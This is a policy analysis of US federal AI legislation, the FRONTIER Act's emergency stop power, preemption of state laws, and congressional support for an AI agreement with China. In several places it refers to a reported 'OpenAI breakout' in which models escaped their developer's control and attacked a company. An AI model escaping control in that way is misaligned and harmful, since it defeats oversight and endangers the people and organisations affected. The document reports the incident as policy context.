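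So the standard could permit large disasters but would be very strict about extinction, if verifiers could estimate the chances. Nobody can yet do this with much confidence, and a company that disliked one verifier's estimate could look for another verifier with a lower one. The bill discourages leniency by requiring the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved prove unsafe, but it also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes.

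The checks might start late or never. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the department could take 180 days to write the licensing rules. Companies would then have up to a year to hire a verifier after the department first licensed one with the capacity for the work, so the duty would probably not apply before mid-2028. If no organisation qualified, it would never apply. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI argues that the government should do the checking itself at first, because no private market for it exists yet.

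An administration hostile to regulation could cause further delay. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the commerce secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, unlike the department's other under secretaries.

If a verifier found a serious weakness, the company would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do, and the verifier would have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. But the July bill does not clearly require the company to carry out the verifier's recommendations. Unless the danger was imminent, the main pressure on a company that ignored them would be the publication of a redacted report.

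### When could the government stop a model?

The emergency power is much stronger. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model would have to contribute materially to the incident by helping someone make or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

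Under Lieu and Moran's Kill Switch Act, the government could give an order only after an incident. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act on a dangerous ability before anyone had misused it. The process has several stages:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an emergency the secretary can skip the notice.
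2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the secretary replaces it with a final order based on written findings.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but only with new findings.

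Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Otherwise a company could evade the order by training a near-identical successor.

A company could challenge a final order in court, but it generally could not challenge a provisional one unless it argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. A secretary who wanted to punish a company could therefore shut down its best model for up to six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. Repeated abuse would at least be harder, because the secretary would have to send Congress a copy of the order within three days and could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

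Companies might accept the power anyway, because the bill would make it the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. When the Commerce Department used export law against two Anthropic models in June, the company cut off all its users to avoid breaking the order, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The bill would replace such improvised action with deadlines and a hearing. A president could still try to avoid this process by citing a different reason, such as espionage.

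Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of the bill's three Republican sponsors, defended it by citing the OpenAI breakout, saying that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would have required OpenAI to report the loss of control, but the 72-hour reporting period starts only when a company has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice the breakout. The government would have learned of it sooner under the bill, but OpenAI would not have detected it any faster.

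### The Senate talks

The draft that Reuters reported in September came out of the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks and is separate from the FRONTIER Act. The senators' draft would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. If the government blocked a model as unsafe, the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

In principle this goes further than the House bill. A company can follow its published safety plan and still build something reckless, and a duty of care could make it responsible for the result. Blocking a release also might not require an imminent catastrophe. But the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any deal had to require developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models.

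Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats. A bill that covered only those could leave out a model that escaped control and did damage in some other way, the danger that most alarmed members in September. Cruz dislikes rules that require permission before a release, so it is notable that he negotiated at all. But this is not strong evidence that he would vote for such a rule, because a chairman can also join talks to shape or delay a bill.

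Cruz had already cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. The talks stalled in late September.

### The bargaining over state laws

The basic trade between the two parties is federal rules in exchange for preemption of state AI laws. Companies would get one set of rules instead of several, and people in states with no AI safety law would get protection. The White House wants preemption for a broader reason. In its March framework, it called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

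The FRONTIER Act would preempt much less than the June draft. States could not impose new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits of how they manage those risks, or report incidents. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. State attorneys general could also ask for the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules.

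But the July bill dropped the three-year limit, so the narrower preemption would last until Congress repealed it. The July bill is therefore worse than the June draft for a state that wants stronger audit rules in 2031, but much better for one that wants to regulate other aspects of AI development.

The clause is also poorly worded. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", which might mean only laws passed after the bill. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which predate the bill. A court would probably have to decide what "new" means.

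Supporters of the trade can argue that states would give up little, because they were never going to pass strict rules anyway. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank report on state and international AI rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones, which mirrored what companies already did, had become law. But this evidence predates the OpenAI breakout and the warnings of September. Florida's attempt to restrict OpenAI that month suggests that some states are now willing to go further.

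The states face a further risk. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that the federal rules might not survive a court challenge. If judges struck down the federal disclosure rules but left the preemption clause in force, the public would have neither the federal protections nor the state ones. Congress could prevent this fairly easily by making preemption depend on the federal rules remaining in effect.

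### Trahan's revisions and the SAFE AI Act

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, just over two weeks after Democrats won the House, and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revisions would keep state laws that are stronger than the federal rules. They would also allow corrective orders, which could close the gap in the July bill if the orders required companies to act on a verifier's findings.

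Both changes should appeal to Democrats who disliked the earlier versions. But they also remove much of what Republicans and the industry were getting from the trade, because companies would still have to follow California's rules wherever those were stricter. Some Democrats may have doubts too, since Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the July bill, praised it for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork".

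The revisions make sense for the House that meets in January, where Democrats can pass a bill without any Republican votes. They make passage harder in the Senate, where a bill will need at least four Republicans. Trahan may be asking for more than she expects to get, which would leave her room to concede some preemption in talks with the Senate.

Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah have outlined another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, which includes an emergency stop power. An outline commits its sponsors to less than a bill does, since the hard choices are usually in the definitions and deadlines. Still, Maloy's support adds to the evidence that some Republicans will accept such a power. Counting her, Nathaniel Moran and the FRONTIER Act's three Republican sponsors, at least five House Republicans have backed proposals that would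 let the government halt a frontier model. That is a small number in a party that won 220 House seats in 2024, but a year before these proposals there was no such House bill.

### Why no bill reached the floor

Preemption is the main obstacle among Democrats. Trahan, Peters and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia accepted it to get a bill. Subramanyam admitted that the July bill was "not perfect" but wanted one that could become law. Other Democrats, including leaders of the party's AI commission, opposed the June draft. A member from California or New York would be giving up a state law that already works for a federal one that the Trump administration would enforce.

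Republicans disagree more about enforcement. Scott Franklin of Florida defended the FRONTIER Act as a targeted bill that leaves startups alone, and Houchin argued that the country needs both innovation and guardrails. Johnson wants companies to regulate themselves, and Republican senators blocked quick votes on two AI safety bills in September. A stronger power to stop models might persuade some Democrats to accept preemption, but it would probably lose Republican votes. Some Republicans, such as Chip Roy, also rejected preemption, so removing enforcement would not have united the party.

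Trump made the problem worse. The White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Just before Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models, which gave cautious Republicans an alternative to support. Republican leaders had little reason to spend floor time on a bill that would split the party and that the president might veto.

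Limited time also made passage less likely. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. By 28 September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

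Democratic control removes one obstacle, since House leaders will no longer need to worry about embarrassing a Republican president. But Trump can still veto bills, so a bill that becomes law in 2027 will probably have to be one he is willing to sign.

### Should AI have its own committee?

Lieu has proposed a House select committee on AI, partly because AI bills are scattered across committees. The FRONTIER Act alone went to two, and other AI bills involve homeland security, export controls or criminal law. A single committee could hire specialists and consider how the bills fit together.

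The committee's value would depend on whether it could write legislation, which House select committees usually cannot do. The select committee on China, for example, investigates and makes recommendations, and standing committees decide what to do with them. In 2002, however, the House had a select committee assemble the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security, and Congress passed it within months.

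Chairs who have waited years to run Energy and Commerce or Science have reason to oppose a committee with that much power. They might be happier with one that only holds hearings. The senior Democrat who told Solender that it would spare other committees' staff from studying AI seems to have meant a committee of this kind. Such a committee could slow legislation, because members could wait for its report before taking a position. The House's AI task force studied AI in 2024 without settling the argument over preemption.

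### What these bills would do for an agreement

The FRONTIER Act would provide some of the mechanisms needed for an international agreement. Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department and name their main owners before building or running a frontier model. The government would learn about serious incidents within three days and get regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. It could also order a company to stop training a particular model, which it may not be able to do with an export order.

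It would be much less useful for enforcing a general limit on training. If the United States and China agreed to a cap, the commerce secretary would have to find that each American model above the cap presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and renew that finding every 90 days. A model could easily exceed the cap without presenting such a risk. Congress would need to add a separate power to enforce limits set by an agreement.

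Even a simple warning system would require changes to the bill, which restricts incident reports to officials with a specific need to know and does not mention foreign governments. A president might claim authority to pass a warning to Beijing anyway, but a clause allowing it would be safer. The June draft had a provision on foreign cooperation that would have kept China out of American-led coalitions on AI standards unless the US Trade Representative certified that it was following World Trade Organization rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft. The July bill dropped the provision, so its sponsors have not had to decide whether their rules for American companies could also serve an agreement with China.

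## Would Congress accept AI commitments that include China?

Congress has never voted on an AI agreement with China. Members have shown what they might accept mainly through letters, interviews and one narrow provision on nuclear weapons. Many in both parties support talking to Beijing about AI, but far fewer have asked for anything that would bind the United States. No Republican in Congress appears to have called for a limit on AI development that both countries would accept.

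Governments can make four kinds of commitment on AI: they can agree to talk, set up a channel to warn each other of AI incidents, adopt the same standards for testing and using AI, or accept a binding limit on what their companies and armed forces build.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In April 2023, Democrats Ed Markey, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and Republican Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred the government from spending money on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon, or choose targets for one, without meaningful human control. The bill would have turned the Pentagon's 2022 promise to keep a human involved in such decisions into law, so that a later president could not drop it without Congress.

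The bill never reached a vote, and Buck left Congress in March 2024. But when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru on 16 November 2024, they affirmed its main idea, the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Five weeks later Biden signed the annual defence bill, in which Congress also stated as American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

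This is probably the closest Congress has come to endorsing an AI commitment that China shares. It is a modest precedent, because neither government seems to have wanted to hand the decision to a machine anyway. The leaders' statement is also non-binding and includes no inspections, and Congress had good reasons to adopt the policy even if Xi had refused to make the same promise.

### The June 2025 hearing

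Some members have argued that dangerous AI is a threat whichever country builds it. At a House China committee hearing in June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the committee's senior Democrat, said nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, before knowing it was safe. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems.

Tokuda's question challenges the view of AI as only a race. The hawks mostly fear Chinese AI that does what Beijing wants. If Chinese AI that escapes Beijing's control would also endanger Americans, the United States has an interest in how carefully China develops it, and being ahead does not protect the United States. But a member can accept all this and still conclude that the safest course is for the United States to win the race. The hearing's full title, *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S.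 AI Must Lead*, reflects a similar emphasis on staying ahead.

### Banks's test

Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, the sponsor of the AI OVERWATCH Act, made the clearest Republican statement on an accord. On 13 May 2026, as Trump met Xi in Beijing, he wrote to five senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. His office published the full letter in *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026).

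Banks thought it "wholly appropriate" to discuss AI with China. He also wrote that it was an open question whether anyone could keep powerful AI systems under control. But he called the idea of a "grand bargain" or an arms control deal naive. He argued that China has a long history of breaking its commitments and that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

He proposed a test for deciding what to discuss. If the United States would want to adopt a policy for its own security, even knowing that China might cheat, it is worth asking China to adopt it too.

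Congress would easily accept a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. It would probably also accept a rule requiring companies to report serious AI incidents, and Banks asked the officials which incidents the rule should cover. A cap on training would be unacceptable, at least to Banks, because he believes America must be the first to build AI that outperforms humans at AI research.

The test would rule out most arms control. Countries usually negotiate because restraint that would be foolish for one country alone makes sense if the other side accepts it too. The United States would hardly have frozen its number of missile launchers in 1972 if the Soviet Union had been free to keep building more.

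Banks is right that adversaries have broken nuclear agreements. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated a 1972 treaty on missile defences. But American satellites spotted it in 1983, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. So his second objection, about monitoring, is more serious.

Banks could also reach a different conclusion by the same test if he came to believe that nobody could control an AI system that improves itself. Refusing to build one would then be in America's interest even if China cheated, and by his own reasoning it would be worth asking China to refuse too.

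### Other senators in May

Banks also cosponsored a resolution on China that Democrat Chris Coons and Republican Pete Ricketts led before the Beijing summit. A news report quoted by Senator Coons's office (2026) described it as a call for a "tough stance". Nine Republicans and seven Democrats sponsored it. One of the Democrats, Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, signed a letter four months later asking for an AI agreement with Beijing. Coons is due to chair the committee that would consider an AI treaty.

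After the summit Bessent said that the two countries would discuss best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Semafor asked three senators about the plan, and their answers did not follow party lines:

- James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported it. He said the two countries needed to discuss parameters "just so there is some kind of international agreement".
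- Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted to know more.
- Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was "very wary". He doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought that talks would probably lead to the theft of intellectual property.

Blumenthal's answer is the most surprising, because he and Josh Hawley wrote one of the toughest testing bills in the Senate. But supporting government testing of American models does not necessarily mean supporting talks with China about them. Lankford's comment is the most favorable from a Republican, but he was responding to a plan from a president of his own party, and "parameters" is a very vague term.

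All ten Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee also responded to the Beijing summit in a joint statement, which called dialogue with China important but said that Trump had failed to advance any objective that mattered to Americans. They criticized what he got from the meeting, which leaves them free to support a better deal.

### The House letter of 18 September

By July the two governments were planning AI talks for September, with Bessent leading the American side. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected them to try to agree on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model. The resignations and warnings at AI companies came two weeks before Xi was due in Washington, and two groups of Democrats wrote to the administration before he arrived.

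Gregory Meeks of New York and Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs of California led the House letter, addressed to Rubio and Bessent. They wrote that the two countries with the most capable AI had "no reliable means" of telling each other about risks. As House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) sets out, they wanted the administration to aim for four things:

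- shared standards and red lines for AI safety;
- a standing crisis channel, which the two governments would also use to report unusual events;
- action to stop advanced AI from spreading to third parties; and
- discussions between American and Chinese researchers.

The third aim is close to what Bessent had already proposed, and the second and fourth would need no new law. How much the first would require depends on the "red line," which could be anything from another one-sentence statement about nuclear weapons to a ban on AI that improves itself.

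The other signatories were Gabe Amo, Yassamin Ansari, Don Beyer, Greg Casar, Joaquin Castro, Jim Costa, Veronica Escobar, Jonathan Jackson, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, Ted Lieu, Sarah McBride, James McGovern, Grace Meng, Kweisi Mfume, Dave Min, Eleanor Holmes Norton, Johnny Olszewski, Kristen McDonald Rivet, Mary Gay Scanlon, Brad Schneider, Hillary Scholten, Brad Sherman, Greg Stanton, Dina Titus, Debbie Wasserman Schultz and George Whitesides. Norton represents Washington, DC, and cannot vote on the final passage of bills.

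The list ranges from Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, to Costa, one of the more conservative House Democrats. That breadth is encouraging for supporters of diplomacy, but a request for dialogue attracts broad support more easily than a bill does.

### The Senate letter of 23 September

Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and 16 other senators asked for more in a letter to Trump on the day Xi's visit began. They wanted a formal agreement on how the two countries develop, test and use frontier models. The signatories included Maria Cantwell, Elizabeth Warren, Duckworth and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, they listed four subjects for the talks: standards for development and testing, the monitoring of models, human control over autonomous systems, and "technological verification" of whatever the two sides agreed.

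The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They suggested the pause as one way to prevent cyberattacks, biological weapons and other harms. They did not make it a condition of an agreement, so a senator could sign without committing to vote for a pause.

The senators thought neither country's safeguards were good enough. Government testing was voluntary for American companies. China reportedly required testing and registration for some AI applications, but the senators were unsure how consistently officials applied those rules. They wanted Congress to keep working on domestic safeguards without waiting for Beijing. They were particularly worried about military AI, because both countries are building it into drones and other unmanned systems.

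They cited as a precedent the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which included ways to check compliance, and called for similarly detailed technical work on AI. The missile treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 involved demanding checks. Soviet inspectors spent 13 years outside a rocket factory in Utah while Americans watched a similar plant in Russia. None of the 17 senators appears to have said whether they would accept Chinese inspectors at an American data centre.

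No Republican signed either letter. This is limited evidence of Republican opposition, because Van Hollen's office presented his letter as the work of Senate Democrats, according to Targeted News Service, and it is unclear whether anyone asked a Republican to sign. Most Democrats did not sign either. Seventeen of the 47 members of the Senate Democratic caucus signed the Senate letter, and about one in eight House Democrats signed the House letter. Some who did not sign, including Ro Khanna, had made similar requests separately. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, demanded tighter chip controls the same day.

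### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump had told the United Nations that week that he opposed a global body to govern AI and would not stifle a technology in which America led, according to Enikos' *Politico* (2026), a Greek article based on Politico's reporting. He did not rule out a deal with China alone.

The first reports suggested that the summit had produced nothing on AI. On the evening of 25 September, ABC News' *Trump-Xi takeaways* (2026) reported that any victories were "shrouded in mystery" and that Trump seemed most interested in persuading Xi to rename AI "super intelligence". Less than four hours later, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which listed two results: a dialogue between the governments on the risks and benefits of AI, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

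China confirmed both results the next day in slightly different words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's new term. The Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue", as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The difference in name hardly matters in itself, but it suggests that the two governments may also disagree later about what they promised.

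The bigger problem is that nobody has explained what the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. In the OpenAI breakout in July, for example, the models attacked an American company and did no known harm in China. Washington might reasonably have kept quiet, or it might have warned Beijing that similar models could do the same.

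The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not settle what to use it for until 1971. That year they agreed to tell each other at once about accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to give notice of some missile tests. The Senate did not vote on either deal. An AI channel with China could develop in the same way without congressional approval, although the administration would probably have to report any significant arrangement to Congress.

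A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. At the summit, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That may make such refusals less likely.

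Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the US and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that "aggressive action together" is very difficult because both also value AI as a way to compete. Other analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought that modest steps could lead to closer cooperation. Xi said at the summit that AI should always stay under human control, which resembles one of the Van Hollen group's requests but doesn't commit China to anything specific.

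Trump said before Xi left that they would meet twice more by the end of the year. They met on 19 November, and Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day. He has not made clear what the guardrails are or whether they are binding. The other meeting may be at the G20 summit in Miami this month.

### Reactions to the summit

Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, was the summit's warmest supporter in the Senate. He called the relationship with China "too big to fail" and praised Trump and Xi for working together constructively, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026). But he said the United States had to keep its lead in AI. His support for contact between the leaders did not amount to support for equal limits on AI in both countries.

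Democrats attacked the summit mostly over subjects other than AI. Ron Wyden of Oregon accused Trump of "giving away the store" in return for weak Chinese promises on farm goods and critical minerals. Jeff Merkley, also of Oregon, criticised Republicans for blocking his resolution on China's intimidation of its critics abroad. In *Lawmakers raise concerns about China as Trump hosts Chinese President Xi*, Reed (2026) reported doubts in both parties about what the visit had achieved.

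This could still hurt an AI agreement, even though none of it was an argument against one. If Trump presented AI limits in a package with tariff cuts or chip sales, Democrats who liked the limits might reject the package.

Human rights could cause similar trouble in both parties. Ten senators, including Republicans Ted Cruz, Tim Scott and Lankford, asked Trump to press Xi to release detained pastors and members of religious minorities. In 1974 Congress made normal trade with the Soviet Union depend on whether Moscow let its citizens emigrate, and the Soviets responded by pulling out of a trade agreement. If senators attached a well-meant condition about religious prisoners to an AI treaty, they could likewise give Beijing a reason to walk away.

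### A new call for a pause

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who cosponsored the Coons–Ricketts resolution, went much further than the September letters in an interview on 6 December. She called for an immediate pause in developing the most advanced AI and a halt to new data centres and to sales of powerful chips to China. She presented this as a matter of national security (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*).

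Slotkin's proposal faces the same objection about China as the Sanders–Casar bill, though her proposed halt to chip sales partly answers it. Her support makes a pause look less like a left-wing cause because she is a former CIA analyst who won her seat in a state that Trump carried on the same day.

She also wants a joint House-Senate committee on AI safety, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. It would be much stronger than the select committee Lieu has proposed. The atomic energy committee could write legislation, and under a 1954 law presidents had to send it agreements on nuclear cooperation with other countries 30 days before they took effect. An AI committee with the same powers would give Congress an early look at a deal with China and another chance to block it.

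### How far does the support go?

The table lists the furthest step that members have publicly supported.

| Members | Furthest step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Daines | Constructive engagement | Remarks |
| Banks | Talks on policies America would want anyway | Letter |
| Lankford | "Some kind of international agreement" | Interview |
| Meeks, Bera, Jacobs and most of their 26 co-signers | Crisis channel, shared standards and red lines | Letter |
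| Van Hollen and 16 colleagues | Formal agreement with verification; consider a mutual pause | Letter |
| Sanders and Casar | International agreements to ban superintelligence | Bill |

Members who agree on little else support talks with China, and Blumenthal is the most prominent skeptic. Few members have openly opposed the incident channel. House Democrats asked for one, Trump agreed to one, and it does not slow anyone's AI development. Jim Banks would presumably ask how much an American warning might reveal about American weaknesses, but that concern could be addressed by limiting what the warnings contain.

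Shared standards divide members more, and whether Congress would accept them may depend on the rules it passes at home. If the United States proposed testing standards to China today, it would be offering to bind itself to rules that Congress has failed to pass. If Congress first made testing mandatory for its own reasons, the proposal would meet Banks's test, because America would lose nothing by asking China to match it. So the domestic bills could make an agreement easier, even though most of them do not mention one.

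Support for a binding limit is much weaker. Sanders and Casar have written a ban into a bill, and the Van Hollen group has asked Trump to consider a pause. A Democrat risks little by asking a Republican president to consider something, and the request does not show how the same senator would vote on a text with inspectors, penalties and a cap on American companies. Republican positions are even less clear. Banks has rejected arms control outright, and most other Republicans have not had to take a position.

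Meeks is due to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee from January and could make House members take a position. The Democratic majority could pass a resolution calling for a verified agreement with China. It would have no legal force, but every member would have to vote for or against it.

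## Which coalitions could supply the votes?

From January, Democrats will have 56 votes in the Senate and at least 260 in the House. If all of them backed an AI agreement with China, it would need the votes of four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster as a statute, or 11 to win consent as a treaty. Getting four looks achievable for a modest agreement, but getting 11 would probably require a Republican president to ask for them.

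### The arithmetic

Each Democratic senator who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed by one:

| Democrats in favour | Republicans needed for cloture on a statute | Republicans needed for a treaty, if all 100 vote |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 4 | 11 |
| 53 | 7 | 14 |
| 50 | 10 | 17 |
| 45 | 15 | 22 |

In the bottom row, a treaty would need votes from half of the 44 Republicans. That scenario is realistic for a strict limit on AI development, since only 17 senators asked Trump in September even to consider a mutual pause.

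Absences can help a treaty, because it needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. If three Republicans stayed away, the number of votes needed would fall from 67 to 65, and a united Democratic caucus would need nine Republicans instead of 11. A senator who feared a primary challenge could therefore help without voting yes. Absences don't help a statute, because cloture takes 60 votes however many senators are present.

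The House is much less of an obstacle. A statute needs 218 votes there, so Democrats could lose 42 members and still pass it. Michele Swers, a political scientist at Georgetown University, told Lee that small groups "wield a lot of influence" when a majority is narrow, but the Democrats' House majority is wide. In the Senate, Democrats can lose only five members on a simple majority vote. Stevenson reported that Casey Burgat of George Washington University expects influence there to move "from individual holdouts to groups of them". One such group could be the new Democratic senators from states that Trump won.

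Overriding a veto would take the votes of 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026) describes Louisiana's two runoffs on 12 December. If Democrats won both, the House number would fall to 28. These numbers matter mainly for domestic AI rules and for laws that limit what a president can negotiate. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute told Stevenson that override coalitions no longer looked inconceivable, particularly on proposals to return power from the presidency to Congress. A law requiring Trump to submit any AI deal for congressional review would be one such proposal. The equivalent law on Iran passed the Senate 98 to 1 and the House 400 to 25 in 2015.

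### What it took to pass New START

The New START treaty with Russia is the best recent benchmark. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. The Senate approved it in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, with support from all 58 members of the Democratic caucus and 13 Republicans. Three Republicans were absent, so the treaty needed 65 votes and passed with six to spare.

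To win those 13 votes, Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear weapons complex. Henry Kissinger and several other former Republican secretaries of state also endorsed the treaty. Both Republican senators from Tennessee, which has one of the main weapons plants, voted for it. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, still voted against it.

An AI treaty with China would have a harder time in the Senate than New START did. Americans had been inspecting Russian missile sites since the Soviet period, but they have never inspected a Chinese AI laboratory, though China does accept international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. New START also kept two arsenals roughly equal, while most Republicans believe that the United States is ahead in AI and can stay there. And inspectors could count missiles, which belonged to governments, but would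 find it harder to measure what private companies are doing with their chips.

The Republican party has changed too. Of the 13 Republicans who voted for New START, only Lisa Murkowski of Alaska will be in the next Senate. Six who voted against it will also be in it, including John Thune, the party's Senate leader, and his deputy, John Barrasso.

The Senate's 2022 vote on the Kigali Amendment, an international agreement to phase down certain refrigerants, is more encouraging. It passed 69 to 27, with support from 21 Republicans. China had already joined, American manufacturers wanted the agreement because they sold the replacements, and Congress had passed a law two years earlier that made the same cuts at home. Republicans therefore gave up little by voting for it. An agreement on AI testing could reach a similar position if Congress first made testing mandatory and the AI companies wanted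 their Chinese rivals to face the same rules. This could not happen with a cap on frontier development, because the companies would lose business they already expect.

### Democrats alone

Democrats can hold hearings and pass a House resolution calling for talks, but they cannot pass a statute without Republicans. They could abolish the filibuster by majority vote, but Stevenson reported that Sarah Binder doubted they would, because doing so would not overcome Trump's veto and would help a future Republican majority.

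That reasoning would be weaker under a Democratic president. If a Democrat took office in January 2029 with a Democratic Congress, 51 senators could abolish the filibuster and approve an agreement with China as ordinary legislation. A later Republican majority could repeal that legislation just as easily, and Beijing would take this into account.

Even then, Democrats would have to stay united. Blumenthal distrusts talks with China. Trade is the issue most likely to split the party on AI. Sherrod Brown, who returns to the Senate in January, spent much of his earlier career fighting trade deals. He might well support a limit on AI but oppose a package that lowered tariffs on Chinese goods to get it.

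Senate Democrats chose Schumer over Chris Van Hollen as their leader on 1 December, by 38 votes to 12 in a secret ballot, according to Lee's *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (2026). Before the vote, NJTODAY.NEWS counted 55 eligible senators in *Democrats to take control of the Senate in January* (2026). ABC News could not establish whether the remaining five were absent or abstained (*Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026).

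Van Hollen, who ran against Schumer for Democratic leader and lost, had led the September letter asking Trump for a formal AI agreement with China. His public supporters included Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, and Elissa Slotkin, who now wants a pause, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). But the contest was mainly about whether the party needed a new leader, so the 38 votes for Schumer were not votes against an agreement.

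The result still matters, because the majority leader largely decides what reaches the Senate floor. Schumer voted against Obama's nuclear deal with Iran in 2015, partly because inspectors might have had to wait 24 days to enter a suspicious site. If he applied the same standard to China, he would want fast access to data centres, and an agreement without it might never get a vote. Fast access would also make an agreement easier to defend to the hawks.

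In an open letter to both candidates in the leadership race, John Hickenlooper of Colorado, a fairly moderate Democrat, asked for a "day-one plan" on AI that included outside evaluation of models (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also suggested a Senate select committee and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems advance themselves without human control. Such a ban would be a real limit on frontier development. However, he did not mention China, so he may have been thinking only of American companies.

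### Adding the conservative populists

Hawley's vote would bring the total to 57. Rand Paul and Ron Johnson are unlikely to support federal rules, and Blackburn's successor is unknown. The populists alone therefore cannot supply four votes, let alone 11.

Populists and progressives would be most likely to split over China, because Hawley once proposed to penalize much AI cooperation with it. They agree more about preemption, which both tend to dislike, so leaving state laws alone might hold this coalition together. But that would make the remaining Republican votes harder to find, because deregulatory Republicans mainly want an AI law to set a single national rule.

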